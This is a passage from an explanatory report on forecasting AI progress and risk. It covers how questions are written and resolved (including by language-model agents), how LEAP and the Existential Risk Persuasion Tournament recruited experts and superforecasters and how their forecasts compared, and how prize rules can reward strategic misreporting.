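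The first group of forecasters had 19 people from a mailing list, recruited through effective altruism events and other forecasting platforms. After that group had finished, the organisers added a second group of online crowdworkers, who had no known forecasting experience and earned about $15 an hour.

The mailing-list group's average forecast had a mean log score of −0.5. The crowdworkers and Van Nostrand's own three-minute guesses both scored around −4. These figures appear to use base-2 logarithms, unlike the natural logarithms earlier in this report. On that scale, giving 70% to something that happens scores about −0.5, and giving it 6% scores about −4.

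The gap is large, but the comparison was unfair to the crowdworkers. They put in less effort, didn't know who would judge the claims, and didn't use the more flexible distributions that protect forecasters from very bad scores. The 95% confidence intervals for the two groups also overlapped for most of the experiment.

A forecast from the 19 people, however, cost about 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly, counting the value of their time and hers but not the organisers'. For the same resources, the forecasters provided about 72% as much information as she did. Together these figures imply that the group's forecast supplied around 86% as much information as hers.

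A smaller group might be more efficient, because most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each claim. But on most questions the first person to answer was also one of the best forecasters, so two people picked at random might not do as well.

The experiment measured the forecasters' agreement with Van Nostrand, not their accuracy about history. If she and the forecasters shared a bias, their agreement would look like accuracy. She had also read their arguments, which could have pulled her conclusions towards theirs. She appeared consistent when she researched two of the claims for another three hours each and reassessed the others from her notes a week later, but these checks wouldn't reveal a lasting bias.

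The average score could also hide the failures that matter most. The organisers gave the example of a venture capitalist whose forecasters always predict "no investment". They could be right 99 times out of 100 and still miss the one company that would have made most of the money. A grantmaker looking for a few exceptional AI safety projects might have the same problem.

### A list written for a funder

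In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, commissioned a long list of questions from Arb Research, a consultancy. *AI safety forecasting questions* (Mathers, Leech and colleagues, 2023) rates the importance of each question from one to three stars. The team also sorted the three-star questions by what someone should do with them. Some suited a public tournament, while others needed a rough calculation, a longer research project or better data. Some looked like forecasting questions but probably couldn't be resolved.

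The list shows how hard it is to keep a question both useful and scorable. One question is how much $50 million spent on information security at top labs would reduce the chance of somebody stealing a leading lab's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A funder could act on the answer, but nobody can observe what happens both with and without the spending. A related question, whether any leading lab will have had its weights stolen by 2028 or 2035, can be answered in principle, although a theft might never be discovered. The answer also wouldn't show what the $50 million would achieve.

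The team wrote its own definitions for recurring terms. A "leading lab" was one that, within the last two years, had carried out a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest so far. Unlike a fixed list of names, this definition allows newcomers to qualify, but it depends on good records of training runs. The team defined automation by comparing the human hours needed to produce the outputs of 2023 with the hours needed later for the same outputs or close substitutes. This is much closer to a labour ministry's concern than the 2019 dictionary's definition, but the team accepted that resolving such a question might take a small research project.

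Many of the questions relied on a resolution council. For one about the extinction risk from much larger training runs, Mathers and colleagues noted that a council might know no more than the forecasters, in which case its verdict would be another opinion. They also included 14 questions about the parameters of Ajeya Cotra's well-known model of AI timelines, although one author admitted in a footnote to being unable to easily find out what those parameters were.

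Metaculus turned part of the list into a public series, *Future of AI* (2024), which opened on January 31, 2024 and now has 69 questions. Will Aldred, an analyst at Metaculus, developed the selection, according to *Metaculus launches Future of AI series based on research*.

### The team's own doubts

Sempere, who finished the list, wrote up the reasons for doubting the exercise, with early input from Yagudin. Even apparently technical quantities, such as the amount of computation a dollar buys, were hard to define. If an AI company raises $1 billion from Nvidia and Microsoft and pays it back to them for chips and data centres, it isn't clear what the computation really cost. The amount of computation is unclear too, since an operation on 8-bit numbers is much less demanding than one on 64-bit numbers.

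Writing several overlapping questions and combining them into an index can capture a vague idea better than any one question. It also takes more work, and forecasters can find it dull to answer many similar questions.

Sempere's more serious complaint was that most AI questions had no connection to a decision. The opening questions in a Metaculus tournament included ones about the price of graphics chips and the number of language-processing papers researchers would post by 2030. He suggested asking whether particular safety research agendas would succeed, or how Open Philanthropy would later rate its own grants. Such questions might be worse by the usual standards because they depend on somebody's judgement, but the Van Nostrand experiment suggests that they can still be useful if forecasters know the judge well. Despite his doubts, Sempere thought forecasting did reasonably well compared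 with other ways of trying to understand the future of AI.

### Measuring whether a question is informative

A team at the Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure which questions would change people's minds (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Conditional Trees*, 2024). They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100, then turned the answers into 75 questions.

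One of these shows that even a concern as broad as AI systems starting to take basic freedoms away from people can be made measurable. The question resolves Yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of several things, such as preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election or restricting the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months.

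Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate of extinction risk. The researchers used the answers to calculate each question's value of information, which depends on both the size of the change and how likely it is. If someone puts the risk at 1%, an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance of raising it to 20% changes the estimate by only about 0.04 percentage points on average, counting the small fall if the event doesn't happen. An event with a 50% chance changes the estimate by 0.5 points if the estimate moves to 1.5% or 0.5% depending on whether it happens, so the less dramatic question is more informative by this simple measure.

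Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). Only eight people gave these ratings, and they may be bad at predicting how their own minds would change. The popular questions also weren't chosen as indicators of extinction risk, so the comparison favours the new method. Still, the result supports Sempere's suspicion that the questions forecasters like to answer aren't the ones decision-makers most need. About 20% of the topics in the new set concerned harms caused by AI, compared with 7% on the platforms.

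The method took a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues suggested shorter interviews and fewer questions, which they thought language models might help write or filter.

### Letting AI write the questions

Language models can now do most of the routine work of writing forecasting questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produced 1,499 questions in less than a week in autumn 2025. AI agents with web access proposed up to seven rough questions from each of 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. Web access was important because models working from memory tended to ask about plans that had already changed, such as a space mission postponed to the following year.

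Other agents added precise resolution criteria to all 14,073 drafts. Separate agents then rated each question for quality, lack of ambiguity and ease of resolution. The system kept only questions with the top rating on all three and removed duplicates, which left about 11% of the drafts. This relies on the fact that it's often easier to recognise a bad question than to write a good one.

To test the generated questions, an expert forecaster carefully resolved 100 of them. Three had no valid answer, one because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the questions are verifiable and unambiguous. On Metaculus, where people write most of the questions, organisers have historically annulled about 8%. The automated system looks better, but the 95% interval for its share of faulty questions runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so it may only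 be about as good as Metaculus.

Other experts who read 149 of the questions in advance were harsher. They accepted 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Many questions were about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, and the answer was almost always No.

AI agents also resolved the questions, with about 95% accuracy. The expert needed 13 minutes per question even with AI assistance, so the full set would have taken about 325 hours. The agents had the most trouble confirming that an obscure event hadn't happened. For example, they wrongly resolved a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The answer was in a database that the agents struggled to search, so a lack of news reports wasn't enough to settle the question.

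This could have prevented the backlog of unresolved questions on Metaculus AI's subdomain, but it doesn't determine which questions are worth asking. Bosse and colleagues built the set to test AI forecasters, and treated relevance to decisions as a secondary quality. The largest topics were regulation, US policy and the economy, and none of the 12 topic groups was about AI. They suggest that future versions could focus on areas such as AI development, and could include conditional questions about what would happen if a government adopted a particular policy. Conditional questions would be closer to what policymakers need, but forecasters would only get scores for the policies that governments adopted.

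## Who makes the forecasts, and does it matter who they are?

A forecast depends on who answers the question as well as on how well the question is written. Platforms find forecasters by letting anyone sign up, inviting people with good forecasting records, paying professionals, or assembling a panel of experts on the subject. The choice could matter a lot for forecasts about AI, because people who expect AI to transform the world may be much keener to make them than people who don't.

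### Open sites, track records and professionals

Open sign-up is the cheapest method because the organisers pay for the site and the questions but not for each person's time. It may also attract capable forecasters whom the organisers would not have thought to invite. It probably misses people who have little spare time or good reasons to keep their opinions private, such as government officials and employees of AI companies.

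It's also hard to tell how unusual the volunteers are. Researchers who survey a list of suitable people can compare those who answer with those who don't, but an open site has no such list. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that in summer 2022, Metaculus users put the chance of a global catastrophe at 30%, while a group of superforecasters gave 9% on a very similar question. The post suggests that Metaculus may be especially popular with rationalists, an online community in which many people worry about existential risk. This is a guess, and worried people can be right, but a policymaker who sees the 30% can't tell how much of it comes from evidence and how much from who signed up.

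Organisers who invite people by track record at least know that their forecasters have been accurate about something. LEAP finds its superforecasters through Good Judgment Inc., which keeps a list of them. Most come from IARPA's competition, and the company added others who did well in its public tournament, Good Judgment Open. LEAP invited 67 and 60 joined. However, *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that superforecasters are about 1.5% of a group of people who had already chosen to enter forecasting tournaments. Inviting people by track record misses excellent AI researchers who have never entered one.

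Some platforms also use professional forecasters, such as the Pros at Metaculus. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a ranking in which AI systems came close to the accuracy of the whole Metaculus community but not to that of the Pros. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) similarly found that, on 464 Metaculus questions, the best models were apparently ahead of the crowd but well behind a group of expert forecasters. Both results suggest that a small selected group can beat a large open one, although the comparison is indirect and the questions covered much more than AI. However, organisers have to pay professionals for every forecast, and a small group of them may share the same habits of thought.

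Subject experts are the most expensive people to recruit. LEAP pays its experts $167 per survey and still struggles to get them. By comparison, the Social Science Prediction Platform, where people forecast research results, takes applications from anyone interested. It pays panellists $200 for completing at least 80% of the surveys over six months, according to its *About the Forecasting Panel*. That is roughly 15 to 25 projects, or about $8 to $13 each.

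### How LEAP found its experts

LEAP's organisers wanted to know what the people policymakers would be most likely to consult think about AI. Murphy and colleagues describe how they listed candidates in four fields:

- The computer scientists were highly cited AI researchers of various ages and authors of top-rated papers at leading machine learning conferences.
- For economics, the organisers listed well-known researchers on AI and technology, members of an existing panel of US economists, and people who had attended conferences on the economics of AI.
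- Industry candidates had contributed to leading models or worked at AI companies that had raised a lot of money.
- The policy list consisted of research staff at institutions prominent in debates about AI, such as Brookings, RAND and GovAI.

The organisers also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI, and 172 people whom other invitees had recommended.

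The original lists had 1,773 names, but too few people took part, so the organisers expanded the lists to 4,013. Of these people, 280 (about 7%) completed at least one of the first three surveys. The share was 11% for policy and only 3.5% for industry. Another 59 experts presumably came from the *TIME* lists and the recommendations, for a total of 339. By current job, 119 were policy experts, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in industry and 68 were economists. Twenty worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

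Because so few people accepted, those who did may not have been typical of those invited. They were about as experienced and as widely cited as the people on the original lists, but 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. The organisers defined these ties broadly, to include anyone whose work focused on AI safety. Only 8% of those who accepted worked at top AI labs, compared with 18% of those invited.

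The organisers corrected for this by reweighting, which means counting some people's answers more than others' so that the panel resembles the original list. Suppose effective altruists on average gave some event a 40% chance and everyone else gave it 20%. Effective altruists made up 28% of the panel, so the average would be 25.6%, and reducing their weight to 14% would lower it to 22.8%. In practice, reweighting made no meaningful difference to LEAP's main results.

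This is reassuring, but reweighting only corrects for characteristics that the organisers measured. They can count each lab employee's answer about twice, but if the employees who take part have more ordinary views than their colleagues, the colleagues' views will still be missing.

LEAP's public group isn't typical either. Most of its 1,400 members had already taken part in long research projects for the Forecasting Research Institute. The organisers recruited extra Republicans over 50 and people without a college education, then reweighted the answers to match the US population. The group may still be more patient and more interested in forecasting than most Americans.

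### Time, pay and attrition

| Group | People in the first three waves | Pay per survey | Median time per survey | Pay per hour at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 339 | $167 | 44 minutes | about $227 |
| Superforecasters | 60 | $83 | 90 minutes | about $56 |
| Public | 1,400 | $8 | 29 minutes | about $17 |

If everyone completed twelve surveys a year, the basic payments would total about $870,000, with more than three-quarters going to the experts. An expert's time costs about four times as much per hour as a superforecaster's. The superforecasters wrote more than 100 words in 47% of their rationales, compared with 25% for the experts.

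Besides its accuracy prizes, LEAP rewards the best rationales in each wave. People and language models jointly judge the rationales, and the organisers keep the criteria secret so that participants can't write to please the judges.

The organisers plan to run monthly surveys for at least three years and to repeat old questions from the second year. The first three waves covered general AI progress, science and AI adoption. Later waves included robotics, AI research and, in Wave 9, catastrophic risks (the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*).

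This plan depends on keeping the same people. The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first two waves but by only 4% between the second and third. The second fall was largest among policy experts, at 7.2%, and smallest among economists, at 1.7%. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. These figures don't quite match, since a 23% fall to 277 would mean about 360 experts had answered Wave 1, more than the 339 in the whole panel. The two reports may count partly completed surveys differently.

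Of the 399 experts and superforecasters who took part in the first three waves, 264 (about two-thirds) completed both Wave 1 and Wave 8, which ran in April and May 2026. That retention rate is quite good for a demanding survey of busy people.

### How much do LEAP's groups disagree?

The four kinds of expert gave very similar forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of fields on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons were statistically significant at the 5% level, and about 20 would be expected by chance alone. The economists weren't consistently sceptical, and the people from industry weren't consistently bullish. The groups were small, though, so the survey could have missed modest differences.

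The experts still disagreed a great deal as individuals. When the organisers combined everyone's probability distributions, about half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. An expert's field is therefore a poor predictor of their forecast, and a policymaker who consults one economist and one computer scientist could hear two very different opinions for reasons unrelated to their fields.

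Experts and superforecasters also gave similar forecasts, which were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of cases. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts in 26% of cases and more in 4%. If one picked an expert and a superforecaster at random, the expert would have predicted faster progress only about 55% of the time, ignoring ties.

A few gaps were large. The median expert expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, compared with 8% for the median superforecaster. Superforecasters were more optimistic about drugs, expecting 45% of sales from newly approved drugs in 2040 to come from drugs discovered with AI, while experts expected 25%. The two groups were close again in Wave 4, when experts predicted 92 gigawatts of very large data centres by the end of 2030 and superforecasters 86, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What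 Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

The public usually expected slower progress than the experts. Its median forecast for the share of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 was 10%, against the experts' 18%. But the public gave a slightly higher chance, 26% against 23%, to a scenario of rapid overall AI progress. Faster progress and much lower use are hard to reconcile unless adoption is very slow, so the broad scenario question may have measured something different from the specific ones.

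### Everyone moved up, superforecasters most

Wave 8 repeated a question from summer 2025 about how much AI will affect society by 2040. Panellists spread their probabilities over the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, forecaster Nate Silver's ranking of technologies. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

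The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who completed both waves:

| Group | Average level, Wave 1 | Average level, Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half in nine months. The table covers the same people throughout, so the change can't be due to new panellists with different opinions. But individuals moved in both directions, with 15% of participants going up by more than one level and 11% going down by more than one. The people who stayed for eight waves may also be more interested in AI than those who left.

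On some questions superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts, which makes it hard to dismiss them as people who always predict slow change. In Wave 8, their median date for an AI that completes 80% of software tasks requiring at least eight hours of expert work was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in Wave 5 superforecasters also gave the earliest date for AI beating a benchmark of their own accuracy, 2028 compared with the experts' 2030.

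### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger gap between experts and superforecasters in an earlier project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Participants forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and the institute paid people with opposing views to try to persuade each other.

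The open call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, sought people who had studied existential risk, formally or informally, and could spend at least three hours a week on forecasting for 12 to 16 weeks. It offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. The organisers also contacted universities, companies and organisations working on existential risk. They chose 80 experts from hundreds of applicants: 32 on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate and 15 on long-run risks in general. The other 89 participants were superforecasters.

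*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast answers to 59 questions alone, then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group. The merged groups debated the questions again, and everyone submitted new individual forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the whole process.

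The organisers paid for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2030. They also gave prizes for rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so that a persuasive but misleading argument wouldn't earn one.

Neither reward works for a question about extinction by 2100, because the organisers can't wait that long and could never pay out if the answer turned out to be Yes. They instead used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant gave a probability and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The people with the closest predictions earned more. If the others are thinking carefully about a question, one way to predict their answers is to think carefully about it too.

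Another way to get a high reciprocal score is to know the people whose forecasts you are predicting. Superforecasters had higher reciprocal scores than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups predicted experts about equally well. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, notes that superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. People with high reciprocal scores also tended to give lower estimates of risk. This would matter if reciprocal scores predicted accuracy about the distant future, but nobody yet knows whether they do.

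### Four months of argument

The median forecasts at the end were still far apart:

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces the population below 5,000, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. If each side had treated the other's judgement as evidence, their estimates should have moved closer together.

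One possible explanation is that the debate wasn't very good. Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He met nobody in his part of the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning. The organisers asked people to concentrate on at least 15 questions each, which he thought spread the arguments too thinly. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. In addition, about half the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters.

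The institute tested this explanation in a follow-up project with 22 people, whom it chose because they were either very worried about AI or very sceptical. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the results in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the topic and, in Karger's judgement, came to understand each other's arguments, but their forecasts hardly converged. They expected even the most informative question they found about events before 2030 to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point, on average.

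The two groups agreed more than it seems from these numbers. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important areas by 2100. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, the worried group put the chance at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon the danger would come.

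Karger and colleagues suspect a psychological cause. People may look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when a question is so distant that nobody will ever prove them wrong. In the 2022 tournament, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. That pattern need not reflect bias, since someone can reasonably think that AI will be safe until it is much more capable. But these participants also overestimated how worried other people would be, which is harder to explain without bias. They had a financial incentive to get that right, so the mistake suggests that they thought their own views were more common than they were.

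The disagreement made less difference to how participants would allocate money and research time. Hadshar reports how they said they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 researchers, and a hypothetical $50 billion among different risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that superforecasters put nuclear risk first for the $50 billion in the survey after the tournament. A funder deciding where to spend a little more could have got similar advice from either group.

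### Who was right by 2025?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. (The Forecasting Research Institute appears to reach 172 by counting the parts of the original 59 questions separately.) The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most accurate group was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, roughly the difference between the middle person in a group of 100 and someone seven places higher. This gap wasn't statistically significant.

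Experts and superforecasters both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and another that continued the existing trend. On these 38 questions, taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was far more than the difference between experts and superforecasters.

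The AI questions were different. These are the probabilities each group gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
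| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts gave the actual outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the other group did. This is good evidence that the experts had the better view of AI in 2022, but it is weaker than four independent successes would be, because rapid improvement in language models drove all four results.

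The experts may also have done better because they expected faster progress in general. This made them less accurate on climate technology, where progress was disappointing. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. People who work on a technology may tend to overestimate how fast it will improve, and that tendency happened to help with forecasting AI in 2022.

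### Does a record in geopolitics carry over to AI?

The case for superforecasters is that much of the skill in forecasting doesn't depend on knowledge of the subject. Someone who looks up base rates, considers several explanations and revises forecasts when the news changes should do reasonably well on most topics. The tournament partly supports this, because superforecasters matched specialists in the specialists' own fields.

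But forecasting habits that work well in one field can fail in another. Questions about world politics are often about whether something dramatic will happen within a few months, and it usually doesn't. A forecaster who learns from hundreds of these questions to expect little change will earn an excellent record. The same habit leads to bad forecasts when benchmark scores go from poor to nearly perfect in three years. McCluskey's account fits this explanation, since the sceptics he met pointed to earlier AI disappointments and to technologies that had affected the economy less than people predicted.

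In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, started a contest in which professional superforecasters from the forecasting company Hypermind predicted scores on MATH and other AI benchmarks. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, while the superforecasters' were furthest below the actual results. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

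According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), however, the experts underestimated progress in the contests even more than the forecasters did. The two accounts may be about different experts. Unlike most machine learning researchers, Steinhardt had designed the contest and thought hard about the benchmarks. In both accounts the superforecasters' forecasts were too low, but it remains unclear whether a typical AI researcher would have done better.

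LEAP's later waves suggest that superforecasters can learn. Between Waves 1 and 8, superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact by about twice as much as experts did. Their general skill may carry over to AI even if their first guesses are poor, although people who relied on those guesses in 2022 would have been badly prepared for 2025.

Supporters of the superforecasters can reply that the experts were unrepresentative. A call for people who have studied existential risk will mostly attract those who already take it seriously, because people who think AI is harmless rarely spend years studying its dangers. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

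This is a good reason not to treat the experts' 3% risk of extinction as the opinion of AI researchers in general. It doesn't show that 3% is too high, because studying a risk can make people worried, just as being worried can lead them to study it. The experts' views were unusual, but they forecast AI benchmarks more accurately, and selection can't explain that away.

LEAP reduces the problem by choosing experts for their prominence instead of their interest in catastrophe, and its experts and superforecasters mostly agree. However, its first waves covered AI's progress and its effects on work, science and daily life. The 2022 groups also agreed on many short-term questions but disagreed about extinction, so agreement in LEAP's early waves doesn't show that better sampling would have removed that disagreement.

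For forecasts of AI over the next year or two, an organiser would probably do best to combine both groups and gradually give more weight to people who have been right about AI in particular. A record on short-term questions is much less helpful for judging forecasts about 2100. The institute divided the tournament's participants into quarters by accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and found no consistent relationship between accuracy and how worried people were about AI or any other long-term risk.

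## What do cash prizes reward, and when do they distort forecasts?

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to report their true beliefs, but only if they want the best possible average score. A cash prize for first place rewards scoring better than everyone else, by any margin, so it can be worthwhile to give up a little accuracy for a better chance of winning.

### Ten people and one prize

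Suppose ten people all believe an event is 70% likely. The person with the best Brier score on this question will get $1,000, and people who tie will split it. If all ten report 70%, each expects $100. If one reports 71% instead, that person wins the whole prize if the event happens, so their expected prize is $700. The exaggeration worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.01² = 0.0001.

The others can do the same by reporting 72% or 73%, and the reports keep rising until they reach 100%. Once nine people report 100%, the tenth does better by reporting 0%, which has a 30% chance of winning the whole $1,000. When seven people report 100% and three report 0%, nobody can gain by switching. Each person's expected prize is again $100, and anyone who honestly reports 70% is certain to lose.

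In this example the average of the ten reports is still 70%, but the median, which many platforms publish, is 100%. The harm therefore depends partly on how a platform combines its forecasts. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) cites a model in which a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. It adds that better methods of combining forecasts consistently beat simple averages and can take advantage of honest reports.

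Contestants behave strategically in practice. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball results on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions. He told Kaggle that he had modelled the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues point out that the organisers of such a contest get distorted forecasts, and contestants spend time studying each other instead of the events.

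### Do more questions solve the problem?

Including many independent questions in a tournament should reduce the incentive to distort forecasts, because a gamble on any one question has less effect on the final ranking. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) simulated a five-question tournament with prizes for the top three. A forecaster who knew the true probability distributions and reported them honestly had a 13.5% chance of a prize against 30 rivals. Distorting two of the five forecasts raised this to 17.3%. With more than about ten questions, there was much less to gain from distorting one forecast.

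But in their other simulations, distorting forecasts improved the chance of reaching the top five. In a tournament with ten yes/no questions, the most successful strategy was to change the forecast closest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random. Honest, skilled forecasters did worst, behind even unskilled ones, who sometimes got lucky. In a tournament with 30 numerical questions, a perfect forecaster had about a 10% chance of reaching the top five, compared with about 15% for each skilled forecaster who made five of their distributions too narrow.

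Even a very large number of questions doesn't guarantee honest forecasts. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) proved that a forecaster who is far ahead can gain by being too cautious. They compare this to a sports team that slows the game down to protect its lead.

Suppose one forecaster knows that each event has a 90% chance of going a particular way, while everyone else reports 50%. If she reports 90%, she wins as long as more than 70% of the events go the way she expects. If she reports 70%, she needs more than 60% of them. With 32 independent questions, reporting 90% already gives her about a 99.9% chance of winning, so reporting 70% raises that chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For that small gain, she would give anyone using her forecasts a probability 20 percentage points lower than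 she believes.

Monroe and colleagues also found that two rivals will be nearly honest if each puts their own chance of winning roughly between 20% and 80% and is quite unsure how the two scores will compare. They expect exaggeration to return when there are several good forecasters, because each then has to beat the best of the others. They suggest showing contestants less of the leaderboard, since people who know they are far ahead or far behind have the strongest reasons to misreport.

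Prizes based on rank may also go to less skilled forecasters. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) concludes that winning is strong evidence of superior ability only if the better forecasters aren't reliably close to the true probabilities. When many contestants are close, the winner may be someone whose small errors happened to be in the right direction. A single victory is therefore much weaker evidence of skill than the superforecasters' sustained accuracy over two years. However, Aldous's model assumes that contestants' errors are independent, and real forecasters often share mistakes.

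### A lottery that rewards honesty

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest with a single prize can always give people a strict reason to be honest unless it picks the winner partly at random. They designed a lottery in which accuracy improves a forecaster's odds. With n forecasters and one question, forecaster i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (Sᵢ − the average score of the others),

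where S is a proper score between 0 and 1, such as one minus the Brier score. Everyone starts with an equal chance, which rises if they score better than their rivals and falls if they score worse. The probabilities always add up to one.

A forecaster's report affects only their own score, Sᵢ, so they maximise their chance of winning by maximising their expected score, which means reporting honestly. In the example with ten people, someone who believes 70% but reports 100% lowers their expected score from 0.79 to 0.70 and their chance of winning from 10% to 9.1%. The only assumption about forecasters' preferences is that they want a higher chance of winning, so the method also works for those who like or dislike risk. The score must have fixed limits, which rules out the ordinary log score.

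For a tournament with several questions, the organisers can average each forecaster's winning probabilities across the questions and hold one lottery. Forecasters then have an incentive to report what they believe, even if the questions are related. But with n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so the best of 100 would win at most 2% of the time.

The other version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But this version assumes that the questions are independent and that forecasters believe they are, which is often untrue of questions about AI benchmarks.

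Skill also takes a great many questions to outweigh luck. Suppose the best of ten forecasters averages 0.9 and the others average 0.8. The best forecaster has an 11% chance of winning each lottery, so over 30 questions they can expect 3.3 wins, while each of the others can expect just under 3.

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the original proof requires about a million questions to reliably pick, from 100 forecasters, one who is within 0.1 of the best on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's improved proof lowers the requirement by a factor of about 40, but it still requires far more questions than an AI tournament has. The paper also proposes a different lottery, in which a small change in one report can't greatly change anyone's chance of winning. This lottery makes people only approximately honest,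 but it needs far fewer questions when there are many contestants.

### Paying by score

A simpler approach is to divide the prize pool in proportion to scores, with no special reward for coming first. Metaculus considered this and found that everyone would get a very small share, according to Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring*. The site wanted to reward its best forecasters more, so it had to choose how steeply payment should rise with score.

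From 2021, Metaculus allocated prizes using a formula derived from the Kelly rule, a betting strategy (Metaculus, 2022, gives worked examples). Each question's score was the logarithm of the ratio of the forecaster's probability for the actual outcome to the crowd's. The site added up these scores and made prizes proportional to the exponential of the total (the product of the ratios), adjusted for participation.

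Such a rule encourages honesty in people who want to maximise the average logarithm of their winnings, but not in those who want to maximise their average winnings in dollars. Suppose the crowd says 50% and a forecaster believes 70%. An honest forecast multiplies their eventual prize by 1.4 if the event happens and by 0.6 if it doesn't, which averages 1.16. A forecast of 99% multiplies it by 1.39 on average, as long as their share of the pool is small.

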